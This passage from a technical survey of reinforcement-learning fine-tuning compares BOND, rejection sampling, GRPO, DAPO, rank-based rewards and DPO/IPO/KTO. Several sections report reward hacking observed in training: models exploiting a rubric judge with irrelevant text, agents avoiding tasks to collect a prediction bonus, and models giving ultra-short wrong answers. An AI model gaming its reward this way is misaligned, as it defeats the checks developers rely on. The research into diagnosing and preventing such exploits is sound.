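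Sessa and colleagues directly tested frozen and moving comparison sets with their method, BOND, which trains a model to produce in one attempt the kind of output that best-of-n selection would pick from n attempts. BOND estimates an output's percentile by comparing its score with the scores of a comparison set, which consists of several outputs from a copy of the model called the anchor.

In a summarization experiment, some runs kept the original model as the anchor and aimed for the best of 4, 8 or 16 of its outputs. Their rewards levelled off, soonest in the runs that used the fewest outputs. Other runs aimed for the best of 2 or 4 but updated the anchor to match the current policy every 1,000 steps, and their rewards kept rising. The runs with a fixed anchor are the best evidence here that gains can stop because a model has met its standard. Their target never changed, so a model that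 matched it had nothing more to learn from the comparison.

The practical version of BOND uses n = 2 and an anchor that follows the policy continuously. In tests on Google's Gemma models, the KL divergence from the original model grew at a steady rate. The nᵏ identity predicts this, because each exact round of best-of-2 eventually adds about 0.69 nats. The reward also kept rising, and it was higher at a given divergence than with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model used in training also produced these scores, so the increase could reflect exploitation of that model. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually causes overoptimization, and every anchor update raises the effective n.

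### Comparisons with policy-gradient methods

REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. They raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower it for outputs with a negative one, so they learn from failures that rejection sampling discards.

Early comparisons favoured rejection sampling. Dong and colleagues reached a reward of 2.29 with their 32-output method and 2.08 with PPO. Gulcehre and colleagues' PPO run reached only 71.6 on German-to-English translation, and its output overlapped much less with human translations. But PPO was hard to tune at the time. When Mukobi and colleagues searched for good settings, PPO raised the reward in only 15 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for their own method. Their method took about six times as long to train.

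With automatic checks and better-tuned baselines, the gap narrowed and then reversed. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each round used 1,024 of them, with four attempts at each. RAFT++, their version of RAFT, adds a limit on the size of updates and a correction for samples from a slightly outdated policy. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, in per cent.

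| Method | Trains on | 7-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct answers | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct answers | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | All answers | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | All answers | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | All answers | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, and progress slowed once entropy was low. When Xiong and colleagues relaxed the limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability, the smaller model kept more entropy and scored higher late in training. This is good evidence that lost variety in the model's outputs was a cause of the slowdown here. The standard was absolute, and the models were still failing nearly half or more of the test problems.

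In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap between rejection sampling and GRPO on a synthetic counting task with at most 100 training problems. The 4-billion-parameter starting model solved 67.3 per cent of test problems. After one round of rejection sampling, it solved between 65.9 and 69.6 per cent, depending on the training problems, even with settings chosen from a search over 27 training runs. GRPO reached 74.3 to 78.8 per cent with a single untuned recipe.

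Fresh samples explained part of the difference. On one set of problems, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of rejection sampling narrowed that lead by 3.2 points. This estimate is rough because testing the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

The mix of problems probably mattered too. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, without the limit of ten per problem that ReST-EM used. In the set with mixed difficulty, only 595 of the 7,961 training examples came from hard problems, where GRPO gained most. So the rejection-sampled model was trained mainly on what it could already do. Chaudhry cautions that the result applies to this recipe and budget, not to filtered fine-tuning in general. Xiong and colleagues, who found only a small gap, drew on far more problems and sampled from the current policy in every round.

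GRPO's advantage was reliability. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98 per cent of them at least once, slightly more than the GRPO models did. Chaudhry also cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which training only on correct answers raised the chance of success on the first attempt but lowered it over many attempts. In the same experiment, training only against incorrect answers often matched GRPO. These results fit the loss of variety under RAFT++.

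Some developers now use rejection sampling between stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical tasks. The developers had the policy from a first stage of reinforcement learning attempt each question four times. They used another model to filter out incoherent reasoning, and favoured questions on which the remaining attempts agreed. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the results and used it to start a second stage of reinforcement learning. Agreement between attempts is an easy substitute for a known answer, but attempts can also agree because they share the same mistake.

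## Group-relative rewards in reinforcement learning

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same prompt. As the model improves, an answer that used to be above average can fall below it. This resembles the best-three rule, but comparing rewards with their average is harmless, unlike other parts of the method.

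The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company behind GRPO, gives the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

PPO estimates the expected reward with a critic, a second network that is typically as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it needs no critic. The update changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to Aᵢ. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy, and developers can add a KL penalty.

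### Subtracting the average

Without clipping or a penalty, the direction that raises the policy's average reward fastest is

the average of R(y) · ∇log π(y), over outputs y drawn from π

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Suppose the developer subtracts a baseline b, any number that does not depend on y, from every reward. The update then changes by the average of b · ∇log π(y). Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), that average is

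Σ π(y) · b · ∇π(y) / π(y) = b · ∇Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so changes to them must cancel out. For the same reason, a model that trains on its own unfiltered output stays the same on average. A baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their expected direction.

The group's mean does depend slightly on y, because each answer's own reward is part of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, shows that this only changes the advantage by a constant factor:

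rᵢ − mean of all G rewards = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1)

The proof applies to the mean of the other rewards because that mean does not depend on the answer being scored. In the later batch of the ten-answer example, the best answer is 4.2 points above the mean of all ten and 4.67 points above the mean of the other nine.

Between the two batches, the mean rose from 63.4 to 94.8. An answer that scores 94 is 30.6 points above the first mean but 0.8 below the second. The expected update is still in the direction of a higher average score, just as it would be with no baseline. The proof doesn't cover the best-three rule, because that rule replaces the score with a label that depends on the other answers.

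Comparing rewards with the group average doesn't turn a limited goal into an open-ended one. If the reward is the score itself, training already favors the highest possible score without the comparison. If the reward is 1 for a score of at least 70 and 0 otherwise, all ten later answers have a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, so they produce no update.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The best answer in the first batch is 20.6 points above the mean, and the best in the later batch is only 4.2 above. Without division by the standard deviation, updates would shrink as the scores bunch together. But the standard deviation also shrinks, from 12.5 to 2.5, so the normalized advantages are almost equal, at 1.64 and 1.67. Division magnifies grader errors as well as true differences in quality, and in the earlier example with grader error, only about 37 per cent of the later score differences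 reflected true quality.

Smaller groups show the effect more plainly:

| Rewards in the group | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.92 | −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (four correct answers, graded pass or fail) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the formula would divide zero by zero, but training code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero. In any other group, the squares of the normalized advantages add up to the number of answers, so a group with trivial differences in reward counts as much as one with large differences.

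With very large groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation would only change how much each prompt counts, because every group for a given prompt would have nearly the same standard deviation. With four or eight answers, the standard deviation varies between groups for the same prompt. Eight failures with minor differences can then influence the policy as much as a mixture of successes and failures.

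For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the goal exactly. Let p be the chance that the policy solves a prompt. Without division, training increases p. With division and very large groups, it increases 2 arcsin √p, which gives a small improvement in p the weight

1 / √(p(1 − p))

The weight is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.9 and 10 at p = 0.99. Both goals reach their maximum only when the model solves every prompt, so division changes which prompts improve fastest but not the final target.

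*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the uneven weighting a question-level difficulty bias. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. It also corrects a second bias. GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, which weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives most weight to prompts that are almost decided. This is true of single answers but not of whole groups. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each wrong answer in an evenly split group of eight. But the absolute advantages add up to 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the second. Without division, the totals are 1.75 and 4, a proportionally wider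 gap.

### When every answer gets the same grade

Pass-or-fail rewards give no training signal when every answer in a group passes or every answer fails. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, call the growing loss of signal from such groups "signal exhaustion". They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each and no KL penalty. Over the run, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3 per cent after 750 steps and fell to 43.0 per cent by step 1,090.

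The model still fell short of the standard on some problems. Its average reward in training levelled off at about 0.55 to 0.62. If it got half the answers right in the groups that still gave a signal, then between a fifth and a third of all groups must have given no signal because every answer in them was wrong.

Exhaustion also explains a plateau better than a decline, since an answer with zero advantage produces no update. The decline needs another cause. The model may have been overfitting, since it had gone through the problems nearly five times by step 750, and the groups that still gave a signal may have made the updates noisier.

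Tan and colleagues restored the signal by ranking quality among correct answers. A second language model graded the reasoning against a rubric, with 0 for fatally flawed, 0.5 for largely correct and 1 for fully correct. The advantage in their method, PAPO, has two parts:

- an outcome part, which is the usual GRPO advantage from pass-or-fail rewards
- a process part, which normalizes the rubric scores among the correct answers only, and is zero for wrong answers

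If all eight answers are correct but one has a rubric score of 0.5 and the rest have 1, the outcome part of the advantage is zero, and the weaker answer's total advantage is −2.65. Pass-or-fail grading alone would not have discouraged that answer. PAPO therefore adds a relative standard to an absolute one that has stopped giving a signal. The added signal can also run out, because every correct answer might reach the rubric's top score.

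PAPO scored 51.3 per cent on OlympiadBench, and only about 44 per cent of answers had zero advantage late in training. It beat the corresponding baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks. Using a larger judge with a five-level rubric raised the OlympiadBench score to 54.7 per cent.

In a set of matched runs, PAPO finished at 49.7 per cent and ordinary GRPO, which does not rank good answers against each other, at 43.0. When Tan and colleagues replaced the rubric scores with random numbers, which ranked good answers arbitrarily, the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO, finishing at 37.4 or 38.5 per cent depending on the number of score levels. PAPO's gain therefore did not come merely from having more updates.

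The same rubric failed when it was the only reward. Accuracy rose to 44.0 per cent over the first 300 steps, then stalled while the answers grew longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps, as the reward approached its ceiling of 1.0. Tan and colleagues sampled three answers to one hard number theory problem. All three began sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated vector exercise and solved that instead. The judge apparently gave high scores to well-formed but irrelevant text like this.

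A bounded, absolute score was not enough protection here, because the model could reach the maximum with wrong answers. Normalization may have helped the failure spread. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, and the judge gives seven of them 0 but mistakenly gives the eighth 0.5, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. Tan and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop of this kind, and PAPO blocks it by giving wrong answers no credit for their rubric scores.

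### Refilling the batch with unsettled problems

Another response to exhaustion is to keep the pass-or-fail standard and change the problems. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. Without this filter, the number of all-correct prompts kept growing, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the updates noisier. With it, training reached the same performance sooner.

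The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update. If prompts arrive at random, the filter therefore doesn't change the update's expected direction, but it makes the average update larger, dividing it by the share of groups that are mixed. Late in Tan and colleagues' GRPO run, 31 per cent of groups were mixed, so a refilled batch would have about 3.2 times as many useful groups as an ordinary one.

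The pass mark for each answer does not change, but the model keeps training on problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. This can continue for a long time, though it takes more and more prompts as the model improves. If the model solves every problem 99 per cent of the time, only 7.7 per cent of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, and the developer needs about 13 prompts for each one kept. At 99.9 per cent, the developer needs about 126. Once the model always succeeds, the batch never fills, and training can continue only if someone supplies harder problems.

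Filtering changes the average advantage within the groups that remain. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this average is a biased estimate of how much better than expected an answer was, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. If the policy solves a prompt 90 per cent of the time, a correct answer is 0.1 better than expected, but its average advantage before division is 0.17 in the groups of eight that remain. Including the all-correct groups, where the advantage is zero, lowers the average to 0.0875, which is the true value times a harmless factor of 7/8. So for prompts drawn at random, the bias matters less than the paper's title suggests.

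*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty and loses the hard ones. It proposes making more attempts at hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, eight attempts have a 7.7 per cent chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have a 47 per cent chance. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems.

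### Trivial differences at full size

Graded rewards seldom tie exactly, so they can avoid signal exhaustion. But as the answers in a group become similar, the remaining differences in reward may mean very little, and dividing by the group's standard deviation still gives them full weight.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in training an image generator. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores turns small differences into large updates. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage". With one reward model, the score kept rising while image quality began to collapse at around step 160, as the colours became severely oversaturated. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

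To fix this, they rewarded each image with its win rate, the share of the other images in its group that it beats. In one test, they kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and only converted its scores into win rates. The full method instead uses a model that compares two images directly. The table gives scores on the paper's own benchmark of how well images match their prompts.

| Training reward | Benchmark score |
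|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from direct comparison | 69.46 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching from scores to relative comparisons is the key stabilizing factor. Converting the scores visibly reduced the dark style but added only 0.70 points to the benchmark score. Direct comparisons added another 5.14, so most of the measured gain seems to come from better judgments.

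Win rates also give trivial differences full weight. With eight images and no ties, they run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and normalization turns them into advantages from −1.53 to +1.53, however similar the images are. But win rates do remove the extra reward for an extreme score. This might explain the weaker drift, because an image that beats the others by being slightly too dark gets the same win rate as one that beats them by being much too dark.

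Small added rewards can cause a more complete failure. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. A bonus for predicting the next observation could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1 points.

When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus may be almost the only difference between them. If attempt i has a bonus of λsᵢ, where λ is its weight, its advantage is

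(λsᵢ − λ · mean of s) / (λ · standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

Normalizing rewards within a group cancels the bonus's weight, so making the bonus smaller does not help until something else accounts for most of the differences in reward. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 0 or 1 per cent in every case, compared with 49.5 per cent without the bonus. The agents learned to stay where they could predict everything and never finish a task. As they failed more often, more groups contained only failures, and in those groups only the bonus distinguished one attempt from another. Once an agent had collapsed, neither removing the bonus nor changing the normalization made it recover.

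Leaving out the division was the most effective fix, with success at 51.6 per cent. Discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6 per cent. The bonus seems not to have helped, since a run with neither the bonus nor the division reached 52.6 per cent. Wang also tried random bonuses that the agent could not influence. These cut success to 23.4 per cent without a complete collapse, so amplified noise does damage, but complete collapse seems to require a bonus that the agent can pursue.

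A filter can miss these groups if it compares total rewards rather than correctness. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. Eight wrong answers of different lengths then have different rewards, so a filter that discards only groups with equal rewards keeps them, while one that checks correctness discards them. The model started at about 71.5 per cent accuracy, and the table shows its accuracy after 40 steps.

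| Groups discarded | Accuracy with division | Accuracy without division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| All correct or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

In the two failed cases, the model learned to give answers of roughly 3 to 18 tokens, because the shortest wrong answer always ranked first among failures. Yu explains the difference between the columns with an example in which rewards in an all-fail group range from −0.30 to −0.05. After normalization, the advantages reach about ±1.4, but without division they reach only ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a mixed group.

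Yu repeated the comparison in an official implementation of DAPO, changing only which number the filter checks. Accuracy ended at 16.0 per cent when the filter used the total reward and 76.3 per cent when it used correctness. Over 40 steps, the run that filtered on total reward never had to refill a batch, while the run that filtered on correctness had to in 29 steps. DAPO's published recipe checks correctness, so it avoids the problem.

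The first column averages four runs, but most of Yu's other results come from single runs. In two of those, giving wrong answers a bonus for being longer or correctly formatted caused no collapse within 40 steps. Yu suggests that a shortcut is most dangerous when it destroys the answer, as extreme brevity does.

One bad reward can also distort the advantages of the other answers in its group. If seven answers score 0 and an eighth gets a positive score by exploiting the grader, the seven each have an advantage of −0.38, whatever the size of that score. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores every answer in two ways and treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability. It gives unreliable answers less weight in the baseline, then shrinks the whole group's update if the group's scores are generally unreliable. A purely relative weighting can't account for every score in a group being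 doubtful, so this second step restores an absolute element. In a test on medical questions, an independent judge's rating rose from 0.271 to 0.317.

### Replacing rewards with ranks

Because reward models learn from choices between pairs of answers, the order of the scores they give should be more reliable than the gaps between them. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order. The best answer in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Four answers scored 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 therefore get advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, as would four answers whose scores were far apart.

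On summarization and chat, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. GPT-5 compared answers from the two methods after equal amounts of training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it chose GOPO's summaries in 52 to 61 per cent of comparisons and GOPO's chat answers in 46 to 59 per cent, depending on the checkpoint and sampling settings.

Some of the extra speed may come from larger updates. With eight answers per group, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues report that KL divergence from the starting model also grows faster under GOPO. Comparing the methods after the same number of steps therefore compares models at different distances from the starting model.

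As long as the scores differ at all, GOPO's advantages never shrink, so answers that are already excellent produce updates as large as mediocre ones do. Training therefore needs a separate stopping rule. For their larger models, Choi and colleagues stopped when the KL divergence reached the level that the smallest model had reached after 500 steps.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use ranks on problems with checkable answers. On these problems, they saw the share of prompts with mixed results fall below 40 per cent. In the hybrid version of their method, RLRR, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and a high rank adds at most 0.1. The pure version uses only the rank, scaled from 0 to 1. In both versions, correct answers always rank above wrong ones, and among correct answers, considerably shorter ones rank above longer ones. The table gives average accuracy,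 in per cent, on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 64.2 |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4 | 65.9 |
| RLRR, pure ranks | 55.5 | 64.1 |

Capping the rank reward at 0.1 would not be enough to stop rank from dominating, because normalization can magnify the differences to full size when every answer in a group is correct, as it did with Wang's bonus. Niu and colleagues therefore also limit the advantages directly, so that a correct answer's advantage can't fall below −0.001 and a wrong answer's can't rise above +0.001. In an all-correct group, training still favours the best answers but barely penalizes the others. In an all-fail group, the least bad failure gets almost no encouragement, which removes the kind of reward that Wang's agents and Yu's model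 learned to pursue.

Niu and colleagues also tested rank-based rewards on writing, which has no answer key. Converting scores to ranks raised the result on a writing benchmark from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with another. With their own reward model, which ranks several answers side by side, the result was 81.33. As in the image experiments, most of the gain came from using a judge that compares outputs directly, and converting an existing judge's scores to ranks added much less.

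## Pairwise preferences and repeated rounds with a learned judge

In the image and writing experiments above, judges that compared outputs directly gave the best results. But a record that someone preferred answer A to answer B doesn't show whether either was good enough, since both could be excellent or both useless. Developers often train models on such records for several rounds, using a judge trained on similar records. The standard may then keep moving while the judge also makes mistakes, and it takes care to tell which is causing harm.

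### What a comparison leaves out

The formula given earlier for predicting people's choices from two rewards is called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answers the reward model predicts raters will prefer. The constant can even differ between prompts, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model that gave 50 extra points to every answer about cooking would fit the comparisons equally well, but cooking answers would reach a pass mark of 70 much more easily than legal advice would.

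A comparison also doesn't measure either answer against what the model in training currently writes. Matrenok and colleagues point out that both answers in a pair may be better than the model's current output, or both may be worse. Training on the pair can then make a good answer less likely or a poor one more likely.

If a judge compares two answers that the same policy wrote independently, each wins half the time on average, however good the policy becomes. Measuring progress therefore requires a frozen opponent or a chain of comparisons between versions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes successive versions of a deployed chat model, compares each version with the one before. People preferred the new version in 50.2 to 52.5 per cent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ten successive updates, each with a 52 per cent win rate over the previous version, would give the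 last version a 69 per cent win rate over the original, provided that preferences are consistent enough for the gains to accumulate.

### Three losses and their targets

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The policy that maximizes average reward minus β · KL has probabilities proportional to π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

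R(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward difference, here called the margin:

m = β · [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

For a pair that A won, the loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability:

DPO loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^−m)

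The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. When raters disagree, the loss on the pairs that B won rises with the margin, so the average loss is lowest where σ(m) equals the share of raters who prefer A. When they all prefer A, no finite margin minimizes the loss.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the preference for A over B is unanimous, the optimal policy never writes B, whatever the strength β of the KL penalty. Small samples make apparent unanimity common. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A about half the time, and with a single rater every preference looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues think a separate reward model reduces this problem in practice, because it fits such data imperfectly and so avoids infinite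 rewards.

Their alternative is identity preference optimization, or IPO. It replaces the reward with an answer's chance of beating answers from a fixed distribution. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between two of them can't grow without limit. For a pair that A won,

IPO loss = (m/β − 1/(2β))²

The loss is lowest at m = 0.5, and any larger margin increases it. The table gives the best margin for a dataset that contains only answers A and B, in equal numbers.

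| Share of raters who prefer A | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

At β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 148 when the preference for A is unanimous, while DPO multiplies them by about a million when A is preferred only 80 per cent of the time.

cDPO, which Sun and colleagues list, is another way to make the target finite. It treats each label as correct only with probability c. At c = 0.9, its loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2.

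IPO's target limits how far the policy moves, but it isn't a standard of quality. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is a fixed distance from the reference model's own preference between the two responses. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, B, the policy can hit the target exactly and still write B more often than the preferred response, A.

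Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, needs no pairs. Each output has its own label, good or bad. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss as the average of w · (1 − h), where w is a weight and h measures how well the policy's probability for the output fits its label:

h = σ(β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − z) for a good output, and σ(z − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))) for a bad one

The reference point z is β times the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. Training code estimates this divergence from a batch of outputs. The labels can follow an absolute standard. If "good" means a score of at least 70, all ten of the later answers in the running example are good.

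The reference point does move, however. It is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the policy's own outputs, so the average log-ratio of those outputs always equals the reference point. The reference point depends on the probability of outputs, not their quality, and its movement can't turn a good label into a bad one. Like DPO's loss, KTO's loss has no minimum at any finite margin, but it flattens out for outputs far from the reference point on either side.

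Within a single round of training, DPO fixes the reference model but not the margin, IPO fixes both, and KTO fixes the label of each output.

### New references and new comparisons

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a typical loop. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the developer pairs higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. The next model starts from the current one and trains on the pairs, with a DPO loss plus a term that makes the winning answers more likely. If the grader only marks answers right or wrong, each pair has one right answer and one wrong answer. A prompt that the model always gets right then supplies no pairs, so even a pairwise loop can run out of training data and stop if the standard is absolute.

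Without such a standard, the outcome depends partly on whether the reference model changes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated IPO with two settings: how closely the reference follows the current policy, and what share of the compared answers comes from that policy.

Take two answers, with A preferred by 75 per cent of raters, a policy that starts by writing each half the time, and β = 1. A's win rate is 25 percentage points higher than B's against any mixture of the two, so every round adds 0.25 to the logarithm of the odds of A over B in the reference. The long-run result is:

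| Reference model | Share of A in the long run |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the original policy | 56% |
| Mixture with weight 0.9 on the current policy | 92% |
| Replaced by the current policy every round | 100% |

The policy's win rate against itself is always 50 per cent in all three cases. In this example, the result is the same whether the compared answers come from the original policy or the current one. The policy moves all the way to A because the reference moves too, and each time the reference catches up, the policy can move ahead of it by IPO's finite margin again.

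Chen and colleagues prove the general version for preferences that follow a consistent ranking. When the reference is fully replaced each round, the policy converges to giving only the top-ranked answer. Any weight on a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, though the policy can still come very close to it. They find similar behavior in repeated DPO.

Preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each new version of the policy can then beat the previous one without any overall improvement, so a developer who tested only against the latest version could see a series of wins. Suppose each answer beats the next 70 per cent of the time and all compared answers come from the current policy. The conditions that Chen and colleagues derive imply that the policy oscillates at β = 0.1 even with a fixed reference, but settles at β = 0.2. If the reference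 is fully replaced, the policy oscillates at any β.

The experiments used 5,042 small preference tables built from human ratings, each covering four answers. More weight on the current policy increased both oscillation and collapse. These were calculations on small tables, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often language models behave this way.

Comparing a policy's outputs with each other has a natural end point. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a result that IPO on fresh comparisons amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play. Ignoring the KL penalty, the equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If preferences among A, B and C are circular, it would be a mixture of the three. Its quality depends entirely on the judge, and an unbeaten policy may be far better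 or far worse than the task requires.

### When preferred and rejected answers become alike

In self-rewarding training, the model also acts as the judge. It writes several answers, scores them, and trains with DPO to prefer its best answer to its worst. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's best and worst answers grew steadily more alike over four rounds. The difference in their quality, as scored by a separate model, shrank to a ninth of its original size.

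The DPO update for one pair is proportional to

β · (1 − σ(m)) · (∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B))

If A and B are nearly the same, so are the changes that would make each more likely, and the bracket on the right approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, assuming a smooth one-to-one link between texts and the model's internal representations of them. Real text only roughly fits that assumption.

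The signal can also become less reliable before it disappears. DPO records only which answer won, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. If the quality gap falls from 1.8 points to 0.2, and the judge's error in estimating it has a standard deviation of 1 point, the judge picks the better answer 58 per cent of the time instead of 96.

The number of usable pairs does not show how different the answers in each pair are. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model produced 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 untied pairs from 5,000 prompts in three successive rounds. These counts are nearly level, but the difference between the paired answers could still have changed from round to round.

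To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues took the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. The table compares this with two other designs over four rounds, using the best win rate against an older GPT-4 model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The starting model's win rate was 6.0 per cent.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Best win rate |
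|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the dataset | Current model's worst | 7.2% |
| Current model's best | Current model's worst | 19.7% |
| Current model's best | Worst from the original or current model | 29.1% |

Correcting for answer length narrows the last design's lead over ordinary self-rewarding to 25.7 against 19.9 per cent. The full method, which also draws preferred answers from a temporary, further-trained model, reached 29.4 per cent in two rounds. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the gain was small, from 32.9 to 33.7 per cent. Ordinary self-rewarding was still improving on this test in its fourth round, so the signal had weakened but not disappeared.

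Freezing the rejected answers kept training going here, whereas in the BOND experiments a frozen comparison set made rewards level off. The results differ because BOND's frozen runs aimed to match the best of a fixed number of the original model's outputs, which a policy can achieve, while DPO has no such target. A policy trained with DPO can always lower the loss by widening its margin over weak rejected answers. Freezing the preferred answers, as in the first row, does set a limit, because a model that imitates them perfectly can't be told apart from them. The low score in that row may also mean that the dataset's answers weren't very good.

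### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show most directly that a comparison has no built-in level at which to stop. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Every training answer in the runs below had fewer.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
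| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, and it used far more than any example contained. If the developer had wanted three headings, training the model to imitate the three-heading examples would have come much closer.

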